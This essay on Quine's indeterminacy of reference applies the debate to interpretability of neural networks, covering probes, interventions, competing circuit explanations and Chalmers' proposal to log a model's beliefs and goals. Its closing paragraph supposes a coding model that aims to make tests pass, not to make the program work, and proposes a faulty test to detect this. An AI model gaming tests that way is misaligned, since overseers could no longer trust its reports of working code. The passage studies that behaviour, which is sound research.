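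Indeterminacy is a stronger claim. Nimtz sets out the argument for it in two premises. The first is that only facts of a certain kind, such as how speakers use their words, determine reference. The second is that many interpretations fit all of those facts. The conclusion is that many interpretations are equally correct. The permutation proof supports only the second premise, and only if the facts are the truth conditions of whole sentences. Someone who thinks other facts help determine reference can accept the proof and reject the conclusion.

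The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that translation is no different from physics, where theories also go beyond the evidence but nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because we could settle on one complete theory of nature, including every physical fact about the speaker, and still translate the speaker's words in incompatible ways. If so, no fact makes one of those translations right and the others wrong.

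Donald Davidson accepted the rival interpretations but drew a milder conclusion. He thought they were alternative ways of recording one stable pattern of behaviour, just as we can give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit without doubting that temperature is real. The comparison suits permuted interpretations fairly well, because a single rule converts one into another. It is less convincing if we want to know whether a speaker is talking about a fox or a hill.

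### Causal links, natural properties and rationality

The most obvious remedy is to add causes to the facts that determine reference. Speakers say "Pip" because of Pip, so they stop if the rabbit disappears but not if the fox and the hill do. Nimtz argues that even Quine and Davidson must accept such facts, since both held that use involves causal dependence, and that these facts rule out all but rather exceptional mappings.

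Causal links work well for foxes and hills but badly for the original example. Williams points out that all three candidates pass the causal test, because light that reaches a speaker from a rabbit also comes from a rabbit part and a rabbit stage. Some permutations pass it too, such as one that swaps each rabbit with that rabbit minus its longest whisker and leaves everything else unchanged. This mapping is one-to-one, so every sentence keeps its truth value, and "rabbit" now applies to things that affect speakers almost exactly as rabbits do. The history of a word's use, which distinguishes elms from beeches, has the same problem.

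Hilary Putnam objected more generally to the claim that causal links fix reference. Saying that reference depends on causes adds a sentence to our theory, and the reference of "cause" in that sentence can be permuted along with that of the other words. David Lewis gave the usual reply, that the causal links themselves fix reference, whatever we call them. A rope ties a boat to the dock even if nobody knows what "rope" refers to. This reply seems right, though it won't persuade someone who doubts that we can single out causal links by talking about them.

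Lewis began with six constraints on interpretation. For example, an interpretation must present the speaker as reasonable and mostly truthful, and must derive sentence meanings from a finite set of simple rules. He doubted that these constraints would settle the rabbit case, and in 1975 he wrote of such a tribe, "You can give their language a good grammar of either kind". But he thought that if two radically different interpretations met all six constraints, that would show only that a constraint was missing.

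Lewis later responded to Putnam by proposing that when several interpretations fit the use of a word equally well, the correct one assigns it the most natural referent. Natural properties mark real similarities between things, while others mark arbitrary collections. "Green" is more natural in this sense than *grue*, which switches from green to blue in 2100. The permuted interpretations all fit the truth conditions of sentences equally well, so naturalness can break the tie. It favors whole rabbits over rabbits without their longest whisker, because whole rabbits form a more natural class.

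The weakness of this remedy is that Lewis took naturalness as basic. He held that some classes are perfectly natural and didn't explain why. A sceptic can ask why a speaker's words should follow a distinction the speaker may not know about. It's also unclear that rabbits are more natural than rabbit stages. If a rabbit is a series of stages, as Quine and Lewis both believed, the stages might be more natural.

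Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, tries to explain why naturalness matters in terms of rationality. On this view, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes them most responsive to reasons. Suppose Sally watches several red balls curve upwards and concludes that all red balls do. Her inference is sensible if her concept is about redness, because redness is the kind of property that can explain what things do. If a permuted interpretation gives her a concept of some bizarre collection of objects, her conclusion no longer explains anything and she looks less reasonable, so on this view the permuted interpretation is wrong.

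Dickie, one of the critics Williams answers, objects by imagining a world where a demon secretly hits the balls with a tennis racquet. Colour explains nothing there, so redness is no better than the bizarre collection, yet Sally can surely still think about the ball she is watching. Williams replies that an explanation can be good without being true. Sally reasoned well from misleading evidence, and redness still made her hypothesis sensible. This reply requires redness to be the right kind of property for explanations even in worlds where it explains nothing. Williams admits that Dickie would have a strong case if that varied from world to world.

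Rationality rules out foxes and hills because a field linguist could make no sense of a consultant who said that a hill was chasing a fox. But it does much less to separate rabbits from rabbit stages, because someone who expected each rabbit stage to be followed by another nearby would predict rabbits' movements as well as anyone.

### What activations add

Quine's linguist had only the speaker's behaviour, while a researcher with a model's weights has something much closer to the complete physical knowledge that Lewis imagined. But the extra data help the researcher choose between rival interpretations only if those interpretations make different predictions about the data.

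Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a model's activations to tell which of the three objects a picture shows, and it is right 94% of the time. If the researcher uses the mapping f to rename both the probe's outputs and the answer key, so that "Pip" becomes "Rusty", the probe is still right 94% of the time. The researcher is justified in using the original labels because pictures of Pip are known to have caused the activations labeled "Pip". Without that causal information, a table of activations would fit all six permutations of the labels.

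Knowing which pictures produced the activations rules out "fox" and "hill" as interpretations, but not "undetached rabbit parts". A probe for rabbits and a probe for undetached rabbit parts would be the same probe, because every picture that shows one shows the other and the training labels would be identical. The truth probes that could equally have been tracking obedience had a similar problem, but researchers could build cases that had one of those properties without the other.

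Interventions can rule out some rival interpretations. Suppose someone proposes that a model counts rabbits by detecting ears, feet and tails and grouping them. A researcher could remove the model's information about body parts and ask it how many rabbits there are. If the count stays correct, the model doesn't count that way. We would have learned something about the model's concept, but we wouldn't have refuted someone who says that the state the model does use stands for "parts of one rabbit", since that is a different label for the same state.

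*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a network trained on the board game Othello. A probe can read from the network's activations which squares hold black or white pieces. When researchers changed the activations from "black on e4" to "white on e4", the network's moves changed to suit a white piece there. Someone who had the two colours on that square the wrong way round would have predicted a different change.

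Rotating the board by 180 degrees, so that e4 becomes d5 and a1 becomes h8, leaves the starting position and all the rules the same. If a network learned only from written lists of legal moves, we could read its state for e4 as a state for d5, as long as we also read "e4" in its output as a name for d5. No test inside the network would show that we were wrong. We know which square is e4 because people have labelled their boards that way, and the network learned its labels from them.

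### Many explanations of one small network

Permuting the labels doesn't change the steps of a computation. Researchers would have a bigger practical problem if they couldn't determine the steps either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the steps can be determined in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A network can compute this in several ways. It can check that A or B is true and that they aren't both true, or it can check for A without B and for B without A. Both methods give the same final answer but use different intermediate values. When both inputs are true, "A or B" is true and "A without B" is false, so a researcher who can look inside the network might hope to tell which method it uses.

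The network answered a single yes-or-no question about two inputs and had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical steps, consistent with their activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the network.

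They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. They tested each match between an algorithm and a set of neurons by activation patching, checking whether the output changed as it should if those neurons carried out the algorithm. They found 159 matches with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

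These counts already leave out readings that differ only in how a neuron's high and low activations are labelled. If a neuron's high activation means "A or B", we could instead let it mean "neither A nor B" and adjust the reading of the next neuron to compensate, much as Quine adjusted "same". Including such relabellings would have multiplied the number of readings by 2⁶, or 64, for a circuit that used all six hidden neurons.

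Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one reading of its circuits. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

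The figure of 45,543 somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the researchers count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons. Many of the 85 circuits may also overlap. Running a circuit by itself is a lenient test, since a circuit can work alone without being what the whole network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. The 159 matches are more troubling because they passed interventions, though this may only mean that one network contains the intermediate steps of both algorithms.

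Perhaps researchers shouldn't expect a single explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams (a different Williams), Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) compare networks with living things, which biologists describe in terms of molecules, cells or organs depending on what they want to explain. They recommend judging a description by how well it helps researchers predict and intervene. This is good advice for explanations at different levels, but Méloux and colleagues compared explanations at the same level with the same purpose. Two such explanations can disagree about what would happen if someone altered a particular neuron, and a further experiment could then decide between them.

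Language models are far larger and do far more at once, so the counts may not carry over. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, have a method that also works on small language models. They ask only whether two models solve a task in the same way, without saying what that way is. For each model, they make a variant by altering components that don't matter to the task. Then they check whether the model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model. They repeat this n times for both models and compute

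score = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where s is the number of times a model was at least as close to its own variant. If the two models work in the same way, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. Then s is about n and the score is close to 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known answers. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 models of each. Models with the same algorithm scored high with one another. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and the other two count. The sorting algorithms scored 0.43 with one another on average, but only 0.01 with the counting ones. Earlier studies had found one circuit for completing sentences such as "John gave the drink to" in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The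 average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

This avoids choosing among thousands of readings, but it depends on knowing which components don't matter. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the researchers took that information from earlier studies of circuits. The method also can't determine what a word refers to. A linguist might establish that two speakers use *gavagai* in exactly the same way and still not know whether both are talking about rabbits or both about rabbit parts.

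### Reading a model's beliefs and goals

Chalmers wants researchers to go further and identify a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. Researchers need to know more than which concepts are active, because "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system that represents "Don't kill humans". They also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal. His long-term aim is thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

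Chalmers thinks this is more feasible for a model than for a person because we can know nearly everything about a model's computation. Davidson tried to work out what people believe from their behaviour alone. Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts, and Chalmers adapts Lewis's project to computers, adding facts about the environment where they matter. Chalmers draws on two principles that many theories of mental content share. One is that a state represents what it carries information about, so a state that is normally active when there are cats around represents cats. The other is that a state represents whatever it leads the system to act on. Probes apply the first principle, and interventions apply the second.

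Chalmers acknowledges that neither principle is likely to be enough by itself, and that theories based on use often leave a state's content indeterminate. Together, the two principles rule out many interpretations. Suppose a robot has a state that becomes active when it sees Pip and makes it carry Pip to a hutch. The log entry "Goal: put the fox in the hutch" would fit neither what activates the state nor what the state does. But "Goal: put the rabbit in the hutch" and "Goal: put these undetached rabbit parts in the hutch" fit both equally well.

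*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that such indeterminacy threatens the whole project of logging a system's beliefs and goals. If a system's attitudes are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, incompatible sets of attitudes may do so equally well. There would then be no unique series to log, and the record would partly reflect the interpreter's choices. The paper argues that this is especially serious for trust, since we call a system trustworthy based on the beliefs and desires we ascribe to it. It concludes that we must either find stricter constraints on interpretation or stop treating attitudes as products of interpretation.

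Chalmers could take the second course, because his project doesn't depend on the view that attitudes are products of interpretation. He also discusses theories on which causal connections or a system's training history determine what its states represent. Like causal theories of reference, those theories would still have to explain why a state represents rabbits rather than their parts. But a log that leaves this question open is just as useful for predicting where the robot will put the rabbit.

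Other rival logs would matter much more. One might record that a coding model wants its program to work, and another that it wants the program to pass the tests. Both fit everything the model does while the tests are sound, but they predict different behaviour when a test is faulty. A researcher can therefore give the model a faulty test and see whether it reports the fault or writes code that passes the test.
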